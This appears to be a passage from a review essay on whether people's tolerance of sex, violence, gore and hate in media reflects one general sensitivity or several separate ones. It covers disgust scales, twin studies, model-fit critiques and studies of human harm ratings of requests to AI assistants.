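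A 1990 cross-national study that Naab describes may reconcile these findings. It found one core group that generally supported free speech and another that generally favoured censorship, while the rest disagreed about which limits were acceptable. If that is typical, a general sensitivity describes those two groups fairly well, and separate sensitivities matter most for everyone else.

Even tolerance of speech may have several parts. In *Psychological pillars of support for free speech*, whose first study had 809 participants, Zakharin and Bates found four correlated dimensions: tolerance of offensive speech, of disagreement, of unorthodox views and of socially divisive speech. A racist speech could fall under more than one of these. One person might want to ban it because it is insulting, another because it sets groups against each other, and the two would judge other material differently.

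### Three kinds of disgust

Surveys about bans mix personal reactions with beliefs about what governments should do. Questionnaires about disgust measure the reactions more directly, and they provide the most detailed evidence that sensitivity to sex is a separate dimension. Tybur and colleagues found separate factors for pathogens, sex and morality, as they had predicted from an evolutionary argument.

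Tybur and colleagues argue that disgust solves three different problems, each of which calls for different information and a different response. To avoid infection, people need to notice things like pus and foul smells and keep well away from them. To avoid sexual partners with whom they would be less likely to have healthy children, people need to know things like whether a possible partner is a close relative. Having seen your mother care for someone as a baby is a good clue that they are. The right response is to avoid sex with that person but otherwise stay on good terms. The third problem is dealing with people who lie, cheat or steal. It makes sense to avoid relationships with them and perhaps to punish them. They think natural selection therefore produced three specialised kinds of disgust.

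This explains why there might be three systems, but not why people who are high on one shouldn't also be high on the others. Hearts and lungs have different functions, yet people with large hearts tend to have large lungs because some people are bigger overall. Only data can show whether sensitivities to infection, sex and wrongdoing vary separately.

For the first of their four studies, Tybur and colleagues asked 14 people to list up to 15 things they found disgusting. This produced 105 suggestions, which fell to 58 after the researchers removed duplicates and items that were too extreme or too specific to one person. Then 160 students rated how disgusting each item was, from 0 to 6. The researchers dropped ten more items because their ratings were too lopsided, including some about incest, which almost everyone found extremely disgusting.

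Parallel analysis pointed to three factors in the remaining 48 items, but to four in the second study, which had 300 students. Tybur and colleagues still chose three, because the fourth factor had few items, made little sense and didn't match the extra factor they had tried in the first study. The third study tested a shorter set of 27 items on 1,118 adults from across the United States. A one-factor model fit very badly (CFI = .49). The three-factor model fit much better (CFI = .86) but fell short of the usual target of .95.

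The fourth study introduced the final version, the Three Domain Disgust Scale, which has seven items for each factor. The pathogen items include stepping on dog poop and touching someone's bloody cut. The sexual items include watching a pornographic video and hearing strangers have sex, and the moral items include stealing from a neighbour and forging a signature. Among 507 students, items from the same factor correlated at about .45 on average, compared with .15 for items from different factors.

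Pathogen, sexual and moral disgust are distinct sensitivities, but they are not independent. Across the four studies, pathogen and sexual disgust correlated at .34 to .42. At a correlation of .40, about 63 of every 100 people who are more easily disgusted than average by pathogens are also more easily disgusted than average by sex. Correlations with moral disgust were mostly lower, at .17 to .39 for pathogen disgust and .26 to .39 for sexual disgust.

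Two items in the early studies are close to what bothers Ana and Ben. Watching pornography loaded .64 and .82 on the sexual factor, and seeing a bone sticking out of someone's leg loaded .45 and .53 on the pathogen factor. Each item loaded almost nothing on the other factor. Together with the correlations between the factors, these loadings imply that the two answers correlated at only about .1. Single answers are noisy, so the underlying sensitivities are probably more closely related than that. Still, you could hardly guess how someone felt about pornography from their reaction to the broken leg alone.

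The three kinds of disgust also correlate differently with other measures. The table below gives the correlations from the second study. Its last row gives the difference between women and men across all four studies, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that women were more easily disgusted.

| | Pathogen disgust | Sexual disgust | Moral disgust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic traits | −.02 | −.25 | −.38 |
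| Feeling vulnerable to disease | .26 | .36 | .06 |
| Agreeableness | .04 | .19 | .23 |
| Neuroticism | .15 | .04 | −.04 |
| Gap between women and men | .08 to .32 | .60 to 1.51 | .04 to .32 |

Callous people were less bothered by dishonesty and somewhat less bothered by sex, but just as bothered by dirt and blood. People who felt vulnerable to disease were more sensitive to pathogens and sex but hardly more sensitive to wrongdoing. One general sensitivity wouldn't produce this pattern, because anything that raised or lowered it should affect reactions to pathogens, sex and wrongdoing alike.

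In the fourth study, women scored 1.51 standard deviations higher than men on sexual disgust, which means that about 93 per cent of women scored higher than the average man. Part of this gap comes from items that describe something happening to the person rather than something seen on a screen. The largest gap, 1.83, was for a stranger of the opposite sex deliberately rubbing your thigh in a lift. The gap for watching a pornographic video was .94, which still puts about 83 per cent of women above the average man.

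One of the scale's three factors is moral disgust, and its items are about theft, lying and cheating. None describes racism or one person attacking another, so this factor is a poor substitute for a measure of sensitivity to hate or violence.

Gore doesn't fit neatly into the scale either. Tybur and colleagues treat wounds and corpses mainly as sources of infection. In their fourth study, they also gave participants the revised Disgust Scale, whose "animal reminder" questions cover exposed intestines, dead pets and graveyards. Disgust at these things correlated at .61 with pathogen disgust and .29 with sexual disgust. Disgust at rotten food and vermin was almost the same as pathogen disgust, correlating with it at .92. Reactions to gore are therefore closer to reactions to dirt than to reactions to sex, but they seem to be partly separate from both. Tybur and colleagues raise this possibility,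 noting that gore and corpses are creepy as well as disgusting.

### Gore, violence and morbid curiosity

Violence and gore often appear together on screen, but each can appear without the other. An autopsy is gory but not violent, and a boxing match can be violent without much blood. One of the few questionnaires that treat them separately measures how much people want to see them, not how much they mind seeing them.

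*The psychology of morbid curiosity* (Scrivner, 2021) introduces the Morbid Curiosity Scale, on which people rate their agreement with 24 statements from 1 to 6. Scrivner defines morbid curiosity as a motivation to seek out information about dangerous things. Six statements are about violations of the body, such as wanting to watch an autopsy or an amputation. Another six are about violence between people, such as being curious enough to attend a gladiator fight. The rest are about the minds of dangerous people, such as interest in an interview with a serial killer, and about paranormal dangers such as exorcism.

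Sensitivities to sex, violence, gore and hate emerged as separate factors in a sample of 376 online workers and students. The first four eigenvalues (10.21, 2.12, 1.87 and 1.35) were well above those expected from random data, and the fifth was below. The factors were moderately correlated, from .40 to .47.

In a second sample of 330 people, the same four factors fit better than a single one (CFI = .92 compared with .78), but they correlated more strongly than in the first sample, at between .71 and .88. With a correlation of .45, about 65 of every 100 people who are more curious than average about one topic are also more curious than average about another. With a correlation of .80, about 80 are.

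Much of this discrepancy probably comes from the method. The first analysis let every statement load on every factor, so one about attending a public execution could load .56 on violence and .29 on violations of the body. The second allowed each statement only one factor, so any overlap had to appear as a correlation between the factors. The averages Scrivner reports for the first sample avoid this problem, and imply that two statements on the same topic correlated at about .59 and two on different topics at about .32. The equivalent figures for the Three Domain Disgust Scale are .45 and .15, so curiosity about different kinds of danger is noticeably more unified than disgust at dirt, sex and dishonesty.

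Men, younger people, and rebellious or fearless people were also more curious about all four topics. These correlations varied in strength, with gender correlating at .45 with curiosity about violence but only .20 with curiosity about dangerous minds. But none changed direction between topics, as the correlation with right-wing authoritarianism did between pornography and hate speech. If sensitivity works the same way as curiosity, violence and gore are closely related, and the main division is between them and sex.

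But curiosity may not be the reverse of sensitivity. If it were, people who are easily disgusted by corpses and wounds would be far less curious about damaged bodies than everyone else. In the second sample, the correlation between this disgust and curiosity was only −.22. At that correlation, about 57 per cent of people with above-average curiosity about damaged bodies would be less easily disgusted than average, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

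Scrivner's account of morbid curiosity helps explain how it can coexist with disgust. He sees morbid curiosity as a balance between the drawbacks of looking at something dangerous and the benefits of learning about it. Disgust adds to the drawbacks but doesn't remove the benefits, so someone can slow down to look at a car crash and feel sick at what they see.

The scale predicts what people choose to look at. In Scrivner's fourth study, 137 people made 32 choices between something morbid and something similar but harmless. They might choose between an interview with an FBI profiler and one with an astronaut, or between two pictures they had each seen for half a second. On average, people picked the morbid option 46 per cent of the time, and those who scored higher on the scale picked it more often (r = .73). In another study, high scorers were more likely to be fans of horror and crime but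 no more likely to be fans of romance.

So curiosity is probably best treated as a separate trait, one that affects what people watch but doesn't show how much the content upsets them. The Morbid Curiosity Scale is good evidence that interest in gore can be distinguished from interest in violence, but weaker evidence that sensitivities to them can be. It has no questions about sexual content, so it can't show how either gore or violence relates to Ana's dislike of sex scenes.

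### Care and purity

Haidt's moral foundations theory is a reason to expect people to have separate sensitivities to sex and violence even when they aren't reacting with disgust. In this theory, moral judgements draw on several distinct concerns, originally five. Care is about suffering and cruelty, and fairness is about cheating and unequal treatment. Loyalty and authority are about one's group and its leaders. Purity, which Haidt also calls sanctity, is about keeping the body and soul from degradation.

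People weigh these concerns differently. Someone who cares a lot about suffering but little about purity might object to a torture scene but not to pornography, while someone with the opposite priorities might find pornography degrading but accept a violent war film. Hate speech should mainly trouble people who care about suffering and fairness. Gore is harder to place, because a torture scene shows both suffering and a mutilated body, while surgery shows a cut-open body without cruelty. The theory therefore gives a reason to separate sex from violence and hate, but not to expect exactly one sensitivity for each content category.

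Researchers measure the concerns with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In *Tracing the threads* (2012), Koleva, Graham and colleagues gave it to nearly 25,000 people to study attitudes to divisive American issues such as abortion and same-sex marriage. Purity was the best predictor of many of these attitudes, especially those about sex, even after allowing for political ideology and religious attendance. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, revised the questionnaire, splitting fairness into equality and proportionality but keeping care and purity separate.

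Answers to the questionnaire are also related to the three kinds of disgust. Van Leeuwen, Dukes and colleagues (2017), in *Disgust Sensitivity Relates to Moral Foundations Independent of Political Ideology*, combined eight samples with 2,478 people from the United States, Britain, India, Belgium, the Netherlands and Japan. They estimated how well each kind of disgust predicted each moral concern, holding constant gender, conservatism and the other two kinds of disgust. Sexual disgust predicted concern about purity fairly strongly (standardised coefficient .32) but barely predicted concern about suffering (.06) or fairness (.01). Moral disgust was the best predictor of concern about suffering (.19) and fairness (.23).

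Pathogen disgust predicted concern about purity only weakly (.07). This fits poorly with one version of the theory, in which concern about purity evolved from avoiding disease, but it supports the case for a separate sensitivity to sex. People who value purity seem to share a reaction to sex more than a reaction to dirt or wounds.

Care and purity still correlated at .37, even though conservatives scored slightly lower than others on care and slightly higher on purity. People who worry about cruelty tend to worry about purity as well, although the two concerns have different links to disgust and politics. The true correlation is probably higher, because the scales were not very reliable. The median alpha across scales and samples was .67, and correcting for that much error would raise the correlation to about .55.

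Supporters of dyadic morality reply that purity is not a separate concern, because people who condemn impure acts see them as harmful. Defenders of moral foundations take Haidt's incest interviews to show that people often condemn an act first and look for a victim afterwards. They also respond that purity scores predict some attitudes better than care scores do, as Koleva and colleagues found for sexual issues.

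The second answer is stronger evidence for separate sensitivities than for separate moral foundations. The care questions are about things like cruelty and emotional suffering, so they don't measure how much harm a person sees in pornography. In a fairer test, the same people would rate how harmful and how impure a particular sex scene is, and say whether they would ban it. Researchers could then check whether the impurity ratings help predict who would ban the scene after accounting for the harm ratings.

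Fisher and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the Florida survey. Support for banning sexual media helped predict support for the campaign against pornography even after they controlled for concern about pornography's effects. People may therefore have objected to more than the harm they thought pornography did. But two imperfect measures of a single attitude would also each improve the prediction, so this result could be consistent with dyadic morality too.

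## The case for a general factor with specific ones beneath it

The evidence for one general sensitivity and the evidence for separate ones may both be sound. A third view is that each person has an overall level of sensitivity but is more or less sensitive than that to particular categories. Ana and Ben have the same average, but Ana is 3.5 points below it for fights and gore and 3.5 points above it for nudity and sex, while Ben's pattern is the reverse.

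The average correlations within and between topics on the Three Domain Disgust Scale (.45 and .15) and the Morbid Curiosity Scale (.59 and .32) give a rough idea of how big each part is. Suppose that a general factor produces the correlations between topics, and that specific factors produce the extra correlation within each topic. The variation in people's scores then breaks down like this:

| | General factor | Specific factors | Everything else |
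|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust: total score | 54% | 36% | 9% |
| Disgust: score for one topic | 28% | 57% | 15% |
| Morbid curiosity: total score | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| Morbid curiosity: score for one topic | 49% | 41% | 10% |

Someone's total disgust score mostly reflects a general sensitivity, but their score for sexual disgust alone mostly reflects something specific to sex. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same answers. But the calculation assumes that a general factor exists, so it isn't evidence for one.

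### Disgust in twins

Twin studies can help explain why people's answers differ. Sherlock, Zietsch and colleagues (2016), in *The quantitative genetics of disgust sensitivity*, measured pathogen, sexual and moral disgust in 1,041 female twins and 170 of their siblings. Genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation between people in each kind of disgust.

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike, genes are the likely reason. In *Why do people vary in disgust?*, Tybur, Çınar and colleagues (2018) report that pathogen disgust in Finnish twins correlated at .49 across 131 identical pairs and .23 across 100 fraternal pairs. Doubling the gap gives a rough estimate of the share of variation due to genes, here 2 × (.49 − .23),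 or 52 per cent.

Fraternal twins were no more than half as similar as identical twins. They would have been more similar than that if upbringing had also made twins alike, and the full model estimated the influence of shared upbringing at zero. The remaining half of the variation came from experiences that twins don't share and from measurement error, which this kind of model groups together. Children resemble their parents in how easily they feel disgust, and these results suggest that they mostly inherit this tendency rather than copy it.

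The same method can show whether the same genes affect different kinds of disgust. Researchers compare one twin's pathogen disgust with the other twin's sexual disgust. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the correlation is .25 in identical pairs and .125 in fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference gives .25, the part of the correlation between the two kinds of disgust that comes from genes that affect both. If those genes matter equally for both kinds, they explain 25 per cent of the variation in each. If genes explain 50 per cent of the variation in each kind in total, the other 25 per cent must come from genes that affect only that kind.

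Sherlock and colleagues separated these parts for all three kinds of disgust at once, using an independent pathways model. The model has a general genetic factor and a general environmental factor, plus specific genetic and environmental factors for each kind of disgust. The pathways are called independent because each general factor affects the three kinds directly rather than through a single underlying trait.

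The general genetic factor had a significant effect on all three kinds of disgust. Pathogen and sexual disgust also had genetic variation of their own, but moral disgust did not.

This result is stronger evidence for specific genetic variation than for a general factor. Random error can't make identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, so whatever is left of sexual disgust after removing the general factor is more than noise. But three kinds of disgust are too few to test for a general factor, and a model with three overlapping sets of genes and no general factor would fit equally well.

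Since moral disgust had no genetic variation of its own, the general genetic factor is statistically indistinguishable from the genetic part of moral disgust. Perhaps the genes that make people quick to condemn a forged signature also make them quick to object to everything else. But the study may have been too small to detect genes specific to moral disgust. Although it included more than a thousand twins, the correlations for pathogen disgust came from only 231 complete pairs. With so few pairs, the simple doubling method has a margin of error of about 45 percentage points either way. The full model should be more precise, partly because it also uses the siblings, but dividing the genetic share into smaller parts adds uncertainty.

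Larger studies have since produced somewhat lower estimates. *Sex, Drugs, and Genes*, a study of 8,118 Finnish twins and siblings, put the genetic share of variation in sexual disgust at 41 per cent. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Disgust Proneness, Contamination Sensitivity, and Their Covariance*, with 7,199 twins and siblings, put the share for general proneness to disgust at 34 per cent.

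The results may not apply equally to men. A preliminary analysis, *Sex differences in the etiology of disgust sensitivity* (2019), also found both general and specific influences, but the mixture differed between the sexes. None of these studies measured reactions to violence or hate.

### Moral concerns in twins

Twin research on moral foundations theory covers concerns closer to violence and hate. Zakharin and Bates (2022) analysed two twin studies with 2,020 people in total. They used a common pathway model, in which genes and environment act on a broad factor that then affects the narrower concerns.

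They found two broad factors, which they call individualising and binding. The individualising factor underlies concerns about care and fairness, and 49 per cent of its variation was genetic. The binding factor underlies concerns about loyalty, authority and purity, and 66 per cent of its variation was genetic. They also had to include a general morality factor in the model, and 40 per cent of its variation was genetic. These percentages are the genetic share of each factor's own variation and don't show how much of the variation in people's answers the factor explains.

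This suggests a structure with three levels: overall moral concern, a leaning towards protecting individuals or upholding the group, and particular concerns such as purity. Concerns about cruelty and purity fall under different factors at the middle level, which fits the evidence that people's attitudes to violence and sex are partly separate.

The evidence for the lowest level is weaker. In their abstract, Zakharin and Bates report genetic influences specific to care, fairness and purity, but in their discussion they say that three of the five specific influences were not significant, which would leave only two. They suggest that people may learn some of the distinctions, such as the one between authority and loyalty. They think it equally plausible that their questionnaires were too short and their sample too limited to detect all the specific effects.

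Other twin studies disagree about how much of this is genetic. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* notes that the only direct test published before it had found little evidence of genetic influence on answers to questions based on moral foundations theory. A preprint summarised in Health & Medicine Week's *Modular Morals* (2024) tested a rival theory with seven kinds of moral value, such as fairness, heroism and respect for property. Models with fewer than seven factors fit poorly, and a general factor was also necessary. But the general factor had no significant genetic component, and the preprint suggests it may reflect response bias.

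Zakharin and Bates (2021) had already found a general factor hard to interpret in an earlier study without twins. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, they used answers from 11,496 people across five studies to look for a model that fit the Moral Foundations Questionnaire well. They first added a general factor that could raise some answers and lower others. People who scored high on it cared more about fairness and suffering but less about authority and purity, so it reflected political outlook rather than general sensitivity.

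They then added a second general factor that could only raise answers. They label it "general/acquiescence" because it could represent an overall level of moral concern or a habit of agreeing with questionnaire items regardless of their content. Adding it raised CFI from .950 to .963, a much smaller gain than the political factor had brought.

The purity questions also split into two groups. One contained two questions, on whether chastity is a virtue and on God's approval, and the other contained the questions about disgusting or unnatural acts. This is another sign that strictness about sex isn't just squeamishness.

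### A scale that measures both levels

Lambe designed her Willingness to Censor scale to measure attitudes to censorship both overall and for particular kinds of content. She drew on First Amendment theory and court rulings. Researchers can add up the answers to all 49 questions, or only the seven about one kind of content, such as pornography, or the seven about one medium, such as television.

The scores for each medium show that specific factors needn't be about content. Someone might want stricter rules for television than for newspapers, whatever the material. Such people would raise the correlation between attitudes to pornography and hate speech on television, and a researcher who ignored the medium could mistake this for a general sensitivity to content.

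Cluster analysis sorts people into groups with similar answers, whereas factor analysis looks for patterns among the questions. If only general sensitivity mattered, the groups would range from lenient about everything to strict about everything. If specific sensitivities also mattered, some groups would be strict about pornography but lenient about hate speech, or the reverse. Lambe describes a manuscript that applies cluster analysis to the scale, but doesn't report its results.

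Wentzel and Lambe's survey, which used a revised version of the scale, offers some indirect evidence for both a general factor and specific ones. Left-wing authoritarians were strict about every kind of content, which is the pattern a general factor would produce. Right-wing authoritarians' results were mixed, and a general factor alone would not explain that.

The National Communication Association reports that extraverts in the same survey were less willing than others to censor five of the seven kinds of content. The exceptions were pornography and political speech, but extraverts were less willing to censor these too once Wentzel and Lambe controlled for right-wing authoritarianism. A general tolerance among extraverts, partly hidden by their politics, would explain this. But Wentzel and Lambe measured extraversion with only a few questions and say further research should check that the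 result isn't an error.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Researchers usually argue for both levels by fitting a bifactor model, in which each question loads on a general factor and a specific one, and showing that it fits better than the alternatives. This is a weak test because bifactor models fit many kinds of data well, including data produced by a different structure.

Bifactor models tend to fit better partly because they have more parameters to adjust. Suppose a questionnaire has 16 questions, four each on violence, sex, hate and gore. Each model has to account for 120 correlations between the questions. A hierarchical model uses 20 loadings, a model with four correlated factors uses 16 loadings and six correlations, and a bifactor model uses 32 loadings.

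Research on mental disorders shows how misleading this can be. Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2019), in *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?*, found 56 studies that had compared a bifactor model with correlated factors. The bifactor model fitted better in 95 per cent of them, and many researchers came to believe in a general tendency towards mental illness.

Greene and colleagues then simulated data from three correlated factors, so they knew which model was correct. In some datasets they added a small complication, such as one question that loaded on two factors. They fit both models to each dataset and compared them on the usual fit indices. The correlated factors model usually did not score better, even though it was correct. In later simulations, Greene and others found that the correct model usually did score better on indices that penalise extra parameters,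 as long as the data had no complications. When there were complications, the bifactor model was better at accommodating them.

Many questions about harmful material involve more than one kind of content. A rape scene is both sexual and violent, a torture scene is violent and gory, and a racist attack is hateful and violent. A bifactor model could easily fit better than competing models for that reason alone.

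Statisticians disagree about whether a bifactor model's flexibility comes only from its extra parameters. Bader and Moshagen fit several common models to three million randomly generated sets of correlations and concluded that it does. If so, fit indices that correct for the number of parameters allow a fair comparison. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues, in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, object that those comparisons didn't hold the number of parameters constant. They argue that the arrangement of the parameters also makes a model flexible, and they designed simulations comparing models with equal numbers of parameters. On either account, a slightly better fit than its rivals is weak evidence for a bifactor model.

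Real general and specific factors may have nothing to do with content. Martoni and colleagues preferred a bifactor model to four correlated factors for their Italian disgust questionnaire, but the specific factors are kinds of reaction, such as anxiety about feeling sick. Because the questions don't name particular things that cause disgust, the general factor can't show whether people who are strict about gore are also strict about sex.

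*Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) found that a bifactor model greatly improved the fit of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in samples totalling 464,229 people. The improvement came from accounting for the questionnaire's two question formats, one asking how relevant something is to judging right and wrong and the other asking whether people agree with a moral statement.

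### Better tests

One stronger test is whether the same questions load on the same factors, to about the same extent, when researchers repeat the study. Bonifay and colleagues point out that in research on mental disorders, the bifactor model kept fitting well even though the loadings varied markedly from study to study, and that some specific factors were unreliable or had loadings of zero or below. Researchers had nevertheless taken the repeated good fit as successful replication.

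A second test is whether the specific factors predict anything that the general factor doesn't. If pathogen and sexual disgust were just two imperfect measures of one sensitivity, each would help predict other outcomes in the same direction. Opposite effects would show that at least one of them also measures something else.

In *Disgust sensitivity predicts sociosexuality*, Hlay (2022) used pathogen, sexual and moral disgust together to predict sociosexuality, a person's openness to sex without commitment. Each kind's effect therefore excluded what it shared with the other two. In both of the larger samples, of 359 and 822 people, those with higher sexual disgust were less open to casual sex, while those with higher pathogen disgust were more open to it.

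The first of these effects is almost guaranteed, because sexual disgust questionnaires include questions about things like taking home someone you have just met. The second is more informative, since questions about mould or body odour don't mention sex. A general sensitivity can't explain why people who are more disgusted by dirt, but no more disgusted by sex, are more open to casual sex.

*Individual Differences in Moral Disgust Do Not Predict Utilitarian Judgments* found a similar reversal in responses to moral dilemmas. People with higher sexual disgust were less inclined towards utilitarian answers, which judge an action by its overall consequences, while people with higher pathogen disgust were more inclined towards them. But the effect of pathogen disgust was smaller, and it was significant only when the model allowed the two kinds of disgust to correlate, so the reversal is fairly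 weak support for specific factors.

The general factor needs a similar test, because it may be broader than sensitivity to harmful content. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* reports four studies in which sensitivity to many feelings, not only disgust, predicted harsher moral judgements. Disgust sensitivity also predicted more extreme judgements on matters unrelated to right and wrong. People who are strict about everything on a content questionnaire may simply react strongly to most things.

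The wording of a questionnaire can affect how strongly its scores correlate with neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and distress. In the research that Tybur, Çınar and colleagues reviewed, two studies using versions of the Disgust Scale found correlations of about .45. Studies using questionnaires that avoid asking whether something would "bother" or "upset" people usually found correlations between .10 and .17. A content survey that asked only "does this upset you?" could produce a general factor that partly reflects neuroticism.

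A better study would ask the same people several questions each about violence, sex, hate and gore, then record which scenes they skip or blur. If both levels exist, a person's general score should help predict all of these choices. Their specific score for gore should improve the predictions for surgery scenes but not for sex scenes. This pattern should hold for people whose answers the researchers hadn't used to build the model. Neither Hlay nor the study of moral dilemmas tested choices about what to watch.

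## The case that the content and its setting matter more than the viewer

A fourth view is that what people accept depends mostly on how severe the content is, whom it targets, what its maker intended and where people come across it. Ana might skip a sex scene when she is watching with her parents but not when she is alone. Ben might look away from a stabbing in a horror film but watch footage of a real one in a documentary about knife crime. If this view is right, a profile of the viewer explains little, however many dimensions it has.

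To compare this view with the others, it helps to split a person's rating of an item into parts:

rating = average + item + person + person × category + person × item

The item part is how much more strictly than average everyone judges this item. The person part is this person's general sensitivity, or how much stricter than average they are about everything. The person × category part covers specific sensitivities, such as Ana's to sex. The last part is the person's reaction to this one item, and it also includes the effects of moods and misreadings. On the fourth view, the item part is large and most of the rest is in the last part.

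A large item part is consistent with a general sensitivity. If everyone ranked scenes in the same order and differed only in how strict they were, one number per person would still describe them well. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, provides a small example. Its four human raters differed in strictness, with median harm ratings from 2 to 4, but ranked the categories of harm almost identically (a rank correlation of .99). The case against a profile therefore depends on the other three parts.

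### Harm ratings of 150 requests to an AI model

In *PluriHarms* (January 2026), 100 Americans each read the same 150 messages that someone might send to an AI assistant. They imagined that the assistant gave a helpful answer and judged the potential harm on a scale from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top.

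The researchers tried to predict the ratings from features of the messages, such as the harmful actions they might lead to, and from traits of the raters, such as age, education, politics, values and empathy.

| Predictors | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the messages | 27.3% |
| Traits of the raters | 2.3% |
| Traits and combinations of traits | 6.9% |
| Features, traits and interactions between them | about 30% |

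Messages that suggested child harm, self-harm or crime got higher ratings than those that suggested psychological or social harm. Ratings were also higher among people who had experienced more abuse online or who used social media more often, and lower among men, liberals and more educated people.

The interactions between traits and content are the closest thing in these results to specific sensitivities. The largest coefficient, .036, was for the interaction between sexual content and a trait that loosely contrasts valuing power and authority with valuing universalism and benevolence. If someone is one standard deviation further towards authority and a message is one standard deviation more sexual, the predicted rating rises by an extra .036 of a standard deviation, or about one point if the ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points. Even for a message two standard deviations above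 average in sexual content, the interaction would add a gap of only about nine points between people two standard deviations either side of average on this trait.

Squaring the coefficient gives the interaction's rough share of the variance, 0.13 per cent. The squares for all 21 significant interactions add up to about 1.3 per cent. Several of the other interactions concern child harm, which had a slightly stronger effect on the ratings of white, straight and liberal participants (coefficients of .032 to .034).

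People who leaned towards authority were slightly more sensitive to sexual content but slightly less sensitive to child harm (−.033). Religious people were also slightly more sensitive to sexual content (.020). One general sensitivity wouldn't produce coefficients with opposite signs, so these results fit the idea that strictness about sex is partly separate, although they suggest that measured traits explain very little of that strictness.

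### Why the gap between 27 and 2 per cent is misleading

The share of variance due to content depends on which content the researchers choose. Suppose that differences between messages contribute 30 units of variance, differences in people's overall strictness contribute 15, and everything else contributes 55. If the researchers switch to messages whose severity is twice as spread out, the messages' contribution quadruples to 120. Their share of the variance rises from 30 to 63 per cent, and the share due to strictness falls from 15 to 8 per cent, although the people are the same.

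*PluriHarms* deliberately included a wide range of severity. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, and a search algorithm chose 150 of the results. The middle three levels of severity supplied 64 per cent of these, so the range could have been wider. The paper acknowledges that this design limits how much traits can explain. Differences between people would probably explain more if the set contained only borderline requests, which a filter is most likely to get wrong.

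The measured traits also describe a person poorly. Two people of the same age, politics and education can differ greatly in strictness, and the 2.3 per cent leaves that difference out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give some idea of its size in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a re-analysis of the same ratings. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI models on people's ratings.) They found that the more consistent half of the raters gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half.

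That gap and its t-statistic of 5.31 imply that people's average ratings had a standard deviation of about 14 points. Ratings between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation above 50, so differences in people's overall strictness must account for at least 14² ÷ 50², or 8 per cent, of the variance. If the ratings were spread evenly over the scale, the figure would be nearly a quarter, not far below the 27.3 per cent for features of the messages. Some of this may reflect how people use the scale rather than how harmful they think the messages are. But overall strictness accounts for at least three times as much of the variance as the measured traits do on their own.

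The published percentages for both people and messages may also be too high. The researchers chose from 91 possible predictors (the 13 traits and their 78 pairs) to explain differences between only 100 people, and some of these predictors will have fitted by chance. The same problem affects the 42 message features in the final model, because there were only 150 messages.

A better analysis would use random intercepts to estimate how strict each person is and how severe each message is, then report how much strictness and severity vary. Factor analysis of the full table of 100 people by 150 messages could then show whether the remaining differences follow content categories.

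*PluriHarms* includes random intercepts for people in one model and for messages in another, but doesn't report how much either varies. It uses factor analysis only on the raters' answers to psychological questionnaires. Ghafouri and colleagues' model has random intercepts for people, but it predicts how inconsistent they are rather than how harmful they find the messages. The *PluriHarms* ratings are public, so other researchers could run a factor analysis on them, but they would first need to combine the messages into category scores because there are more messages than people.

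People's ratings are also noisy. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of three pairs of equivalent requests that were worded differently. In 16.7 per cent of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request. Some of what looks like a personal reaction to a particular message is therefore probably carelessness or a response to its wording. That weakens the fourth view, because variation that neither a profile nor the content explains isn't necessarily a sensible response to circumstances.

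### When each rater has their own baseline

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four collections of online comments that people had rated for hatefulness, offensiveness or toxicity. They used random intercepts for both raters and comments. Their method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so only fairly clear ones remain.

In two of the collections, no trait such as age, gender or politics predicted the ratings on its own. Most of the surviving effects (5 of 7 in one collection and 11 of 15 in the other) were features of the text, such as how many negative words it contained. An earlier analysis of one collection had found differences between demographic groups. Maurer and colleagues suggest that those differences may have disappeared because their model gave each person a separate baseline. The *PluriHarms* model of traits had no such baseline, so it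 treated each person's 150 ratings as independent evidence about the effects of that person's traits. This makes its trait effects less certain than they look.

This is good evidence that demographics are a poor guide to who is strict, but it doesn't show that people are equally strict. The personal baselines measure general sensitivity, and a filter could estimate a person's baseline from their ratings without using their age or politics. AI models predicted a person's *PluriHarms* ratings better when given some of that person's other ratings than when given everyone's average, so people differ in ways that carry over from one message to another.

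The other two collections fit the fourth view better. In one, about 40 per cent of the surviving effects involved both a trait of the rater and particular kinds of words. For example, women may have given higher ratings than men to comments with slurs about prostitution. When Maurer and colleagues randomly split the raters into two similar groups, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

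In the last collection, only two personal measures predicted toxicity ratings in all three samples that Maurer and colleagues drew: whether the rater was fine with seeing that particular comment, and whether the rater thought the site should remove it. They conclude that disagreement may come more from how individuals react to certain items than from traits or items alone. But someone who wants a comment removed will tend to call it toxic, so these two measures come close to repeating the toxicity rating.

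### Who is attacked, and how

Experiments can show more directly that content matters, because researchers can change one thing about a post and randomly assign people to see different versions. In 2022, a team of political scientists showed 5,130 American adults a social media post about gay people, billionaires or a pickup driver with Christian bumper stickers. Some people saw a post that was hostile to the target but not abusive. Others saw an uncivil post, an intolerant one, or one that threatened to punch the target in the face. Everyone then said whether the platform should leave the post alone, add a warning label, show it to fewer people, remove it or suspend the account.

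Compared with the merely hostile post, incivility and intolerance each raised support for some kind of action by about 19 percentage points. Threats raised it by 42 points. The target mattered almost as much:

| Target | Support for any action, averaged over posts | Increase caused by a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Billionaires | 21% | 30 points |
| Christian pickup driver | 36% | 36 points |
| Gay people | 58% | 57 points |

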